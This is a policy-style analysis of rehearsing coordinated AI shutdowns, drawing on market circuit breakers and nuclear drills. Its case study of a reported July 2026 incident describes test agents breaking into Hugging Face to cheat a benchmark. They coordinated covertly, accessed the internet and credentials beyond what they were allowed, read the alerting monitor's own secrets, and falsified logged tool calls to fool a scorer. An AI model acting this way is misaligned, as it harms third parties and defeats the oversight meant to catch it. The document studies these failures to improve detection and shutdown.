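A channel test can be much smaller than a shutdown drill. One provider sends a message marked as an exercise, and nobody changes or shuts down a model. Because the test takes little effort and disrupts no customers, organisers can repeat it on different nights and without notice. They should record the results each time.

| Measure | What to record | A result that looks better than it is |
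|---|---|---|
| Right person | Whether the message reached someone who can order a halt | A press officer or general security inbox received it |
| Acknowledgement | Time until that person replied and repeated the main facts | An automatic reply arrived in two seconds |
| Authentication | Time taken to confirm the sender, and whether recipients rejected a forged message | Everyone believed the genuine message without checking it |
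| Fallback | Time until the message arrived by another route after the main one failed | Staff had a second phone number but never called it |

Reaching every company quickly depends heavily on backup contacts. Suppose five companies each have one duty officer who answers within 15 minutes 80% of the time. If the officers' availability is independent, all five answer in time in only about 33% of tests. If each company adds an equally reliable backup and the sender calls both people at once, the chance that at least one answers in time rises to 96% at each company, and the chance of reaching all five companies rises to about 82%. The benefit is smaller if the same meeting or phone outage can make both people unreachable.

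The acknowledgement should show that the recipient understood the message. A duty officer could repeat which model is affected, what the sender has stopped and when the next update is due. The organisers should record when the message arrived, when the officer acknowledged it, and when the person with standing authority heard about it. If the warning takes 50 minutes to reach that person, the organisers can use these times to tell whether the company needs a better alert tone or a shorter chain of command.

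Authentication matters more when the danger is an AI system that can write convincing messages or imitate a voice. Recipients could call back on a number agreed beforehand, or check a digital signature. Organisers should occasionally send a forged warning, after telling senior staff at each company so that nobody stops a real service. They also need to count genuine warnings that recipients wrongly reject. Four separate checks can make a company's channel almost impossible to fool, but they might take half an hour while the attack continues.

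To test the fallback channel, organisers should forbid use of the usual one partway through the exercise, without warning. A lost connection is easier to handle than a possibly compromised one, because everyone notices it. If an intruder may be reading or altering the messages, staff have to decide to abandon a channel that still seems to work. The fallback should also be independent of the systems that the providers may stop. If the emergency chat and its backup both run on the same cloud, halting that cloud could also cut off the messages confirming the halt.

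## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 as an unrehearsed test

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires models to find and exploit software flaws. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents had inferred that the platform might store the benchmark's solutions and were trying to cheat. The attack was an unplanned test of almost every stage of a response, and the companies have published times for many of those stages.

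OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigate at its offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI never meant to exist, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The inquiry covered events up to 13 July but not OpenAI's own investigation and repairs, so most of the times given for its staff's actions come from the company's own account.

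### Hugging Face ends the attack on its systems

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first read internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates the last recovered action to 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. The intrusion lasted about 57 and a half hours.

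Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection of the attack only to "earlier this week". If the week began on Monday, staff noticed the attack on the same day that they cut the agents off. In that case, the attack went unnoticed for at least 43 hours, and staff took at most about 14 hours to understand the alarm and act on it.

Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them, and the alerts were rated less severe than they should have been. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day. Most of the attack happened over a weekend, so a weekday morning drill would probably have missed this weakness.

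Hugging Face's staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it would usually take. A functional exercise could expose this problem by giving responders realistic attack logs and making them use the model named in their emergency plan.

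At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents using the message board, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process probably killed them. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this was in effect an accidental halt. The remaining agents carried on for more than 36 hours, until Hugging Face locked them out. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from 11 July, 3,892 from 12 July and 1,130 from 13 July. A provider that had stopped the same share of its agents on purpose might have reported success while the others were still copying source code.

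### A pause that OpenAI lifted too early

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. Notification failed inside one company, between a team that had seen the behaviour and the people with authority to act on it.

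The response to the 27 June alert failed at a later stage. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an internal software service both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. Faster verification would not have helped much, because the responders already had most of the information they needed and made the wrong decision.

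OpenAI paused some evaluations in early July. The agents' traffic knocked out the software service late on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC the next day. It took the service offline, closed the security holes it had found, and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC that evening, and agents had regained internet access by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours later.

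The technical repair was quick, but it left the cause in place. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about and restarted the same kind of test with agents that would look for new ones. Gruetzemacher's warning about restarting before removing the cause fits this case. An exercise could test for the same mistake by giving one team the observation from May and a different team the decision to restart, then checking whether the observation reaches the second team in time.

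### How the two companies found the connection

Hugging Face could lock the agents out, but it couldn't switch them off, and it didn't know whose they were. In its disclosure of 16 July, it said it still didn't know which model was behind the attack, and that it might be a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight one. It reported the attack to law enforcement. On 13 July it had also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were using a Modal customer's environment as a base, and the agents lost access to that environment too.

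OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company realised during this exchange that OpenAI's agents were involved. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, but OpenAI's later written report gives 17 July.

The second contact, on 20 July, went differently. While investigating an alert from its own systems, OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside account. It asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and that it had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that the two companies were probably investigating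 the same incident and announced its involvement on 21 July.

Neither company has said what time of day these contacts took place or whether staff used email, telephone or something else. Hugging Face is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, so the agreement between the Forum's members did not give the two companies a ready channel.

The contact on 17 July may have been a missed opportunity. Hugging Face has not said when it first saw the OpenAI server name. If it already had the name by then, exchanging a short list of servers and accounts could have revealed the connection two days before OpenAI's own alert. An exercise could reproduce the situation by giving each of two companies half the evidence and timing how long they take to compare it. The organisers should let the companies talk about something else first, because in July the two companies were already in touch but asked the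 wrong question.

### Where the time went

OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC. The halt was a response to a later attack, in which agents had gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. It did not help end the attack on Hugging Face, which had locked the agents out six days earlier.

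| Interval | Length | Response stage |
|---|---|---|
| From the first data read to Hugging Face noticing | 43 to 58 hours, if it noticed on 13 July | Detection |
| From Hugging Face noticing to the agents' last action | At most about 14 hours, on the same assumption | Verification, decision and execution |
| From the first data read to OpenAI's alert | 8 days 7 hours | Detection |
| From that alert to the first runs being stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes | Verification and decision |
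| From then until OpenAI had blocked all new runs | Between 6 and 30 hours | Execution |
| From that block to the shutdown of the last known copy in the model family | About 9 days | Execution and confirmation |

OpenAI began switching its agents off about 205 hours after data was first stolen from Hugging Face. The alert came 199 hours after the first theft, so detection took up 97% of that time. The evaluation was fully blocked at some point on 20 July. Even if that took until midnight, execution would account for only about 13% of the whole period, and it could be as little as 3%. Halving the execution time would have saved at most 15 hours, while noticing the attack as soon as it began would have saved more than eight days.

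A functional exercise that started with the alert on 19 July would have left out those eight days, but it would still have covered an important delay. The agents were active during the five and a half hours before the halt, and at 14:43 UTC they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets. Axios notes that these included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, which might have helped the agents interfere with it.

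Switching off the model everywhere took much longer than stopping one evaluation. By 23 July, OpenAI had a report that all work involving the family of research models behind the attack had stopped. But OpenAI says that all training and use of the main model ended on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family that had been handling a little traffic. If OpenAI had been part of a joint halt and had confirmed its shutdown on 23 July, the other participants would have relied on a false confirmation for six days.

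OpenAI is building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent, which suggests its responders had no single control for this in July. A live drill could test the tools by starting a few harmless runs in unusual places, without telling the responders where, and checking whether a company-wide stop order reached every run.

### Pausing unless the alarm is false

Press accounts disagree about what OpenAI's new 30-minute limit covers because the company's technical report sets two limits of that length. An automatic monitor reads the reasoning and actions of agents during training and testing. When it flags something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The second limit applies to the most severe alerts, which page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alarm is false, OpenAI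 expects them to pause the activity, though they may stop it sooner.

The first limit therefore covers notification, and the second covers verification and decision. If both limits are used in full, an hour passes before anyone starts to pause the work, and execution takes more time.

The more important change is that when staff are unsure, they now need a reason to let an evaluation continue. On 27 June, they didn't stop the evaluation because they decided they had no reason to. If the new rule had applied to the security alert of 19 July and the page had gone out at once, staff would have had to begin the pause by 12:33 UTC, about five hours earlier than they did and more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

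However, the rule applies only to the most severe alerts. The alert of 27 June concerned a scan of OpenAI's internal network, which a monitoring system might rank as an ordinary security problem. Someone still has to decide which behaviour is severe enough for a page, and misjudging this would bring back the old default. OpenAI says it is developing triggers based on severity and clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. The restart rules would address the error of 7 July more directly than a faster page would.

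OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page quickly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes fully automatic shutdown for severe problems as the final goal. This would remove the delay of waking someone up and persuading them to act. It would also make false alarms more disruptive, since nobody could dismiss them first. The company would still need someone on duty who can stop the system by hand, as engineers had to do when a kill switch failed on 20 September.

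### Testing a new monitor on an old attack

OpenAI claims that its current monitor, which was not running on these evaluations in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI reached this conclusion by testing its monitors on records of what the agents had thought and done.

OpenAI does not say which event it counts as the moment of the breach. If the breach began with the first data read, the page would have arrived before 04:38 UTC on 10 July, nine days earlier than the alert that OpenAI acted on and at least five hours before the agents discovered the Hugging Face credentials that let them start the attack. If it began with the first command that the agents ran on Hugging Face's servers, at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, a page a little over a day earlier could have come after the agents had the credentials.

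Unlike most exercises, this test used real evidence, so nobody had to guess how a misbehaving agent would write. Many of the agents were frank in their reasoning, and one that declined to join in called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking". The result is good evidence that the records contained warning signs, that software can recognise them, and that they appeared early enough to be useful.

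The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence about how well OpenAI's monitor would detect the next attack. OpenAI says it improved the monitor's ability to spot the types of behaviour seen in this incident during its investigation. It does not say how much of that improvement is in the deployed monitor, but a monitor adjusted with knowledge of an attack should be expected to find it. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's designers had not studied. Anthropic's or Meta's records could provide one if either company were willing to share them.

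OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate for the test. The July evaluations involved tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly paged staff about 0.1% of 20,000 agents, they would receive 20 false pages, which would take ten hours to review at the full 30 minutes each. After a few nights like that, staff might start dismissing alerts, or pause so much research that managers relaxed the rule. Replaying the attack alone cannot reveal this problem because it contains few innocent runs, so OpenAI would also have to run the monitor on weeks of ordinary work.

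It is also unclear how consistent the result would be. Anthropic's monitoring caught some simulated attacks in some trials but not others, so OpenAI would need to repeat its test many times to show that the early page was not luck.

The monitor also relies on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they studied contained tool calls that agents had falsified, so the log showed one command while the agent ran another. These were small, obvious trials aimed at fooling an automatic scorer, and the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning. A later model that knew about the monitor might hide its reasoning as well. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified transcripts unless the monitors use a different set of logs.

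Even a reliable page would only have started the response, as the decision of 27 June shows. OpenAI could test how people would respond now by feeding the July records into its live alerting system one night and timing the duty staff from the page to the pause. The records would need to be altered first, because everyone in the security team will recognise the originals.

### Slower discoveries in Australia and at Anthropic

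OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role nine days after the agents first took data. People affected by other incidents from the same months waited far longer to find out. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered the Australian government's health statistics portal, which covers the public insurance scheme Medicare. This was discovered only in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September.

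| Incident | First unauthorised access | Discovery | Affected organisation informed | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face probably on 13 July; OpenAI identified its role on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Three organisations breached during Anthropic's evaluations | As early as April | Date not established | Dates not established | 30 July |

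The Australian government learned of the access 84 days after it happened. The discovery came in August, 44 to 74 days after the access, and the notification took another 10 to 40 days. The slow notification is harder to excuse than the late discovery. In July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the company's credentials, so it could warn another party quickly when it needed that party's help.

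Much of the difference between the two cases may be due to Hugging Face detecting the intrusion itself. It had caught the intruders and published a warning before OpenAI knew about them, and it had its evidence ready when OpenAI called. An organisation that hasn't noticed an intrusion depends entirely on the developer to find and report it.

Less is known about the timing at Anthropic. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the breaches occurred during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The public disclosure therefore came 13 to 17 weeks after the earliest of these evaluations. Without the dates on which Anthropic noticed each breach and told each victim, it is unclear whether the company was slow to detect the breaches or slow to report them.

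### No request to other developers

None of the published accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face, or Wijk and colleagues mentions anyone asking another AI developer to halt. There was little reason to, because all the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's systems, but Hugging Face did not know this before 20 July. To stop the attack at its source before then, Hugging Face would have had to ask every major developer to suspend its agents on suspicion, and it could not have reached anyone running an open-weight model privately.

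Asking developers to check their own logs would have been much less disruptive. Hugging Face could have sent each of them the server and account names it had found and asked whether they appeared in its logs, with a yes or no due by a set time. Such a check does not interrupt any service, so it would make a good first exercise for rival companies. Organisers could plant a match in one company's logs and time how long the company takes to admit to it. They should also record how the other companies establish that they have no match. The agents in July were running in an internal test, so a company that searched only its public products could have wrongly answered "no".

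A broader halt would have been easier to justify once the problem was known to extend beyond one company. Axios reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. A shared pause on risky cybersecurity tests would have given OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta time to check their closed environments. OpenAI instead paused some of its own training, and its account of that decision does not mention asking anyone else to do the same.

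Developers who wanted to look for similar weaknesses also had to wait for public details. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's long technical account with OpenAI's short list. OpenAI gave a fuller description in its talk on 5 August and published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after it first admitted its involvement. It may have told other developers more in private. If it didn't, they spent those weeks running their own evaluations without knowing exactly which warning signs OpenAI had missed.

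## Stock exchanges, where rivals rehearse stopping together

US stock exchanges compete for the same orders, but when share prices fall far enough they all stop trading together, and they rehearse the stop several times a year. The mechanism is called the market-wide circuit breaker. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), prepared by the exchanges and several trading firms for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces it to the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in one day. A presidential task force concluded that exchanges should design coordinated halts in advance, because chaos and failing systems would otherwise stop the market. The exchanges introduced the breaker the following year, and its current version halted trading four times in March 2020.

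### From a falling index to a halt

The trigger is based on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) sets out three levels in its *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), all measured against the index's close on the previous trading day.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | From 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | After 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
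| 13% (Level 2) | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

If the index closes at 6,000 on Monday, Tuesday's thresholds for Levels 1, 2 and 3 are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. If the index drops to 5,580 at 10:20 a.m., trading stops until at least 10:35. A further fall to 5,400 after the restart has no effect, because Level 1 can stop trading only once a day and the index is still above Level 2. A fall to 5,220 at 2 p.m. would stop trading for another 15 minutes, but the same fall at 3:30 p.m. would not, so that the exchanges can still hold an orderly close at 4 p.m.

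S&P Dow Jones Indices, a private company, supplies a new index value every second. A central data processor, which also combines prices from all the exchanges, compares each value with the day's three levels. If the index crosses one, the processor sends a message to the whole market, and each exchange then issues a halt for every stock it lists, as Cboe's *U.S. Market Wide Circuit Breaker FAQ* (2025) explains. According to the CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* (2020), the rival exchanges NYSE, Nasdaq, Cboe and IEX all stop trading when they receive the processor's message, without waiting for those individual halts. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, halts off-exchange trading.

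The breaker is a standing authority to halt trading. The exchanges decided when to halt when they wrote the rule, so nobody has to decide on the day. They can debate whether 7% is the right threshold during a calm year.

Trading restarts in a fixed order. The exchange that lists a company's shares first holds an auction, which collects buy and sell orders and sets a single opening price. Other exchanges wait until that auction is over and they have received the price limits within which the share may trade. If a restart message reaches Cboe too early, its system holds the message until the 15-minute halt ends.

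### Saturday tests

The data processors run industry-wide tests four times a year. OPRA (2025), the service that distributes options prices, scheduled the 2026 tests for Saturdays on 11 April, 25 July, 12 September and 5 December. Three include a practice switch of the data service to a backup site, and the September test adds a Level 3 closure. TXSE, a new competitor, rearranged its own Saturday testing to match the July session (*Updated Test Schedule*, 2026).

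These tests fall between a functional exercise and a live drill. Real computers exchange messages over their usual connections, but the market is closed, so no investor loses a trade. An AI developer could run the same kind of message test at any hour. But because AI services have no closing time, it would have to interrupt some customers or build a separate copy of its systems to test the shutdown itself.

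The exchange must take part in every industry-wide test, and its designated member firms must take part in at least one a year. Under MIAX's *Market Wide Circuit Breaker Testing Information and Member Designation Standards* (2026), for example, the exchange ranks firms by their trading volume from January to March and designates the largest until together they account for at least 70% of the total. It does this separately for firms that send in orders and for market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell. Smaller firms may also take part.

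Leaving out up to 30% of the volume is acceptable because a broker that misses the halt message can't trade once the exchanges have stopped. Similarly, a business that uses an AI model through the developer's service can't use it once the developer shuts the service down. But a cloud company or large customer running its own copy would carry on if it missed the message. A test for AI providers would therefore need to include everyone who controls a copy, however small their operation.

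After a test, each designated firm signs a statement covering four tasks: receiving the halt messages, receiving the restart messages, receiving the related market data, and sending orders in its usual way after the halt. Under NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026), firms attest only that they "are able to or have attempted to" do these things, so a firm that tried and failed can still sign.

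A firm that could not process a message must identify the message and, if it knows, explain why. The exchange keeps the statement, and the SEC can inspect it. The rule, as it appears in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Chicago, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022), has no pass mark, no deadline for repairs and no repeat test. AI providers that adopt this reporting rule should add all three, since an unrepaired fault in a developer's shutdown system could leave a dangerous model running.

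Preparing for a test can be as useful as holding it. The exchanges already had a shared rule for stopping and years of practice when they planned their first rehearsal of the morning after a Level 3 closure, in 2019. While planning it, they discovered that they intended to reopen in different ways. They also found that one data processor would have rejected some official closing prices sent during such a halt. They fixed both problems in March 2020 and successfully tested the common reopening procedure that September.

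### Four halts in March 2020

The current levels date from 2012, and the market first reached one of them as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. All four halts were at Level 1, and the MWCB Working Group timed them to the second.

| Date in 2020 | Index down 7% | First reopening auctions | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
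| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | Down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. The working group calls the stop timely but doesn't report how long the slowest exchange took, which would matter most for a joint halt.

CME, which runs the main market in S&P 500 futures (contracts on the index's future value), did not subscribe to the processors' data. It learned of each halt on a conference call run by NYSE, and its staff then manually halted trading about one minute after the trigger. Traders exchanged around 4,400 contracts in the meantime. If futures count as part of the market, the joint halt time was at least a minute, even though the stock exchanges' signal was automatic. A test of the processors' messages would not have measured this delay, because CME did not receive them.

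Some options exchanges were also slow to stop trading. They had to halt about 900,000 types of contract, and over the four days they cancelled roughly 5,000 trades that went through after the halts. Nasdaq has since changed its options systems to remove the delay. AI providers could rarely undo actions that went through late, because nobody can reverse the theft of a password or take back an email that an agent has already sent.

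The conference call shows how useful it is to open a line early. On each of the four days, NYSE started the call and emailed a prepared list of contacts before the index had fallen 7%, then kept the line open until every security was trading again. It could do this because the warning signs were public, which may not be the case for AI providers. Before the first three halts, futures had fallen overnight by 5%, the most CME then allowed, and on 18 March the index slid for about two hours before it reached the trigger.

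Reopening also went largely as planned. All the companies in the S&P 500 were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and everything else within 30. The fourth restart was the fastest. The working group suggests that practice helped, as did the midday timing, because every share had been trading that morning. Despite years of testing, some firms had been unsure during the first halt how the exchanges' rules on entering and cancelling orders differed.

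Whether the halts calmed the market is less certain. The working group thought they had, because prices became steadier after trading resumed. The SEC called the evidence inconclusive in its order making the breaker permanent, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022). Prices usually swing most at the start of the day and then settle, and three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, leaving too little earlier trading for a proper comparison. The SEC did accept that the halts had worked mechanically and had apparently done no harm.

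Outside research is mixed too. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed, but buyers returned to the shares that had fallen furthest. It also found that reopening times differed significantly between exchanges. The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, concluded from the same four halts that circuit breakers are effective, though its members have an interest in that conclusion.

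For AI, whether the halts stopped trading matters more than whether they calmed traders. A market halt is meant to change how people behave when they return, whereas stopping a rogue agent is enough to end its activity. March 2020 is good evidence that competitors can stop within about a minute on a shared signal, but it provides only four halts in ten days, all at the lowest level. The breaker had not tripped again by April 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump tariffs rattle markets, S&P 500 eyes 7% circuit breaker threshold* (2025).

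### China's four-day experiment

China introduced its own market-wide breaker at the start of January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The market hit both levels on 4 January and again on 7 January. The authorities suspended the breaker after four trading days.

Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell before an expected halt and so help cause it. Later that year a subcommittee advising the SEC cited evidence that selling in China had intensified as the market approached a 7% fall. It recommended raising the fall that triggers the first US halt from 7% to 10%.

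The design of the Chinese breaker makes this explanation plausible. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who might need cash had a strong reason to sell at once. Something similar may have happened in the United States on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. and resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the market had fallen far enough to close for the day. Reviewers of that event thought the small gap between the two thresholds and the threat of an early close might have added to the selling.

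However, heavy selling close to a threshold doesn't prove that the threshold caused it. A breaker trips only when investors are already selling heavily, and bad economic news would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare falls of similar size and speed with and without a breaker, but four days in one country provide little data.

The MWCB Working Group rejected the idea that the US levels of 7% and 13% have a magnet effect. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07% but recovered without a halt. On 16 March it fell 12.18%, short of the second level. The only member who had also sat on the earlier subcommittee changed position and agreed that the 7% level could stay. But the US levels are six points apart, and the second brings only another 15-minute pause, so the March figures support the US design without showing that the Chinese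 one was harmless. The working group drew no conclusion about the 20% level, which closes the market for the day and is therefore the closest match to China's 7%.

An AI shutdown with a known threshold could also cause a rush. If customers expected every major model to go offline at the next alarm, they might hurry to finish large jobs, which would add load and give more work to agents that might be faulty. A developer might speed up a training run to finish before the halt, or delay reporting an incident that would trigger it. Organisers could look for this in a tabletop exercise by announcing that a halt is likely in an hour and asking each company what it would do in the meantime. The Chinese case also suggests keeping the triggers for a short pause and a long closure well apart, so that the pause does not set off a rush before the closure.

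### What AI providers could copy

AI has no counterpart to the most important part of a market circuit breaker, a public number that everyone accepts as the trigger. No index measures how close a model is to escaping its developer's control. Numerical triggers could work for the accidents that Gruetzemacher's automatic breakers address, such as runaway spending. They would work less well against a deliberate attack, because a capable model might learn the limit and stay below it.

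Even a well-chosen threshold needs updating. In 1988 the exchanges set the first trigger at a fall of 250 points in the Dow, then equal to 12%. By 1996 share prices had risen so much that 250 points represented only 4.5%. The exchanges later switched to percentages, starting at 10%, so a fall of about 9% within minutes in May 2010 did not trigger a halt. A fixed limit on computing power, like the one Miotti proposed, would also become outdated as hardware and training methods improved.

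Exchanges also face problems that no index can measure, such as technical faults. An SEC notice explains that, under the plans that govern market data, exchanges must honour a regulatory halt declared by the exchange that lists the stock. AI providers could copy this rule more easily than the 7% trigger. When a developer declares one of its models unsafe, every cloud company that serves a copy would have to stop it without repeating the investigation. Developers could write this duty into their hosting contracts now. Such contracts would not make a rival stop a different model with the same flaw.

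AI providers could also rely on a single source for the shutdown signal. The exchanges all use the S&P 500 value calculated by S&P Dow Jones Indices, so they lose no time checking each other's figures. An AI standards body or government office could similarly verify a danger once and send the same signed message to every provider. But it would depend on the affected developer for much of its evidence, while S&P Dow Jones Indices works from public prices. A single source could also fail. S&P calculates the index in three data centres, but the working group still called it a single point of failure because no independent organisation could take over. S&P said it intended to arrange such a backup.

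AI companies have no binding rule for stopping together like the one stock exchanges have for halting trading. NYSE's older Rule 80B said the exchange "shall halt trading in all stocks", as quoted by BrokeAndBroker, and halts are still mandatory under the current rules. The SEC approves these rules and can reject weak ones. In 2021 it questioned NYSE's first proposal for testing because the proposal did not require NYSE itself to take part or anyone to keep reviewing the design. AI companies have no common regulator with that power, and a private promise to stop together could expose them to claims under competition law. They could draft the rule themselves, but a government would have to make it compulsory.

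Equal treatment would be only partly possible for AI providers. NYSE Chicago told the SEC that the circuit breaker gives no exchange an advantage because all of them stop at the same time. Exchanges also sell much the same service, so they lose similar kinds of business in a halt. A ban on AI agents with internet access would hurt a company that sells mostly agents far more than one that sells mostly chatbots. Investors also have few other places to trade during a halt, because FINRA's halt covers trading outside the exchanges, but AI users could move to a foreign provider or an open-weight model.

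Providers could copy the order in which exchanges restart, but not the fixed timer. A fifteen-minute halt gives traders enough time to look at prices and send new orders, and the exchanges reopen even if the bad news has not changed. On 16 March 2020 the index fell further after the restart. An AI provider that restarted on a timetable could bring the danger back, as OpenAI did in early July 2026. A joint restart should begin only after a check by someone other than the affected developer. The developer could then restore its own model first, while the companies that host copies wait for its message.

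Another difference is that the breaker works only during the regular trading day. According to the *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the LULD Plan's committee was still working on limits for overnight trading in individual shares. AI providers would need cover at all hours from the start, since an attack can begin at a weekend, as the one on Hugging Face did.

The review after a halt is the easiest part for AI developers to copy. Within six months of any market-wide halt, the exchanges and industry representatives must report to the SEC. They must also review any day on which the market falls by more than 5%, even if trading doesn't halt, and any change to how an exchange reopens after a halt. AI developers could hold similar joint reviews whenever one of them pauses a model or comes close to doing so. This would have given them several cases to study in 2026.

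## Nuclear plants and power grids, where drills are timed and scored

Emergency drills at US nuclear power plants have a pass mark, whereas a trading firm can sign off on a test that it failed. If a plant's staff complete fewer than 90% of the scored tasks correctly and on time over two years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) increases its oversight of the plant. The electricity industry runs a larger exercise, GridEx, in which hundreds of organisations respond to the same imagined attack, but its organisers publish recommendations rather than scores. An AI shutdown drill could set time limits for tasks, as the nuclear drills do, and involve many organisations at once, as GridEx does.

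### Fifteen minutes to classify, fifteen to notify

US nuclear plants sort emergencies into four classes, from an unusual event up to a general emergency, in which a dangerous release of radiation beyond the site is possible. Each class has a list of emergency action levels, which are observable conditions, such as a radiation reading, that automatically place the plant in that class. Staff therefore don't have to debate what counts as an emergency while one is happening.

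Federal rules require a plant to be able to declare the right class within 15 minutes after operators have evidence that conditions have passed one of these levels. It then has another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. In a general emergency, staff also recommend ways to protect the public, such as evacuating an area or telling people to stay indoors.

In a nuclear drill, the first time limit starts when the evidence reaches the operators, even if nobody has yet understood it. OpenAI's responders had most of the information they needed on 27 June 2026 but let the evaluation continue. Under the same rule, drill evaluators would have recorded a missed classification 15 minutes after that information became available.

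NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), the inspectors' procedure in force since July, defines the second limit. The authorities named in the plant's emergency plan must learn at least the class of the emergency within 15 minutes of the declaration. If the plant can't reach one of them, its own review should record the delay. Inspectors treat a delay the plant could have prevented, such as one caused by an out-of-date phone list, as a possible violation.

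Nuclear drill scores don't cover stopping the reactor. An automatic protection system can do that within seconds, and the NRC tracks emergency shutdowns separately. For an AI provider, though, carrying out the shutdown may be the slowest stage.

### One number for several tasks

The NRC calls its score the drill and exercise performance indicator. It covers the previous eight quarters:

score = (tasks done correctly and on time ÷ opportunities to do them) × 100.

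The NRC first planned separate scores for classifications, notifications and protective recommendations. According to its *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), it combined them because a typical one-reactor plant would have only about 60 opportunities a year. These would include about 25 classifications, 25 notifications, five recommendations and five notifications of those recommendations.

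The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, sets out detailed scoring rules in its *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), which it produces with the NRC. Real emergencies and officially evaluated exercises always count, as NEI's *Counting of DEP Opportunities from an Actual Emergency* (2019) notes. Plants may add other drills that they formally assess, but they can't remove a result because it was poor.

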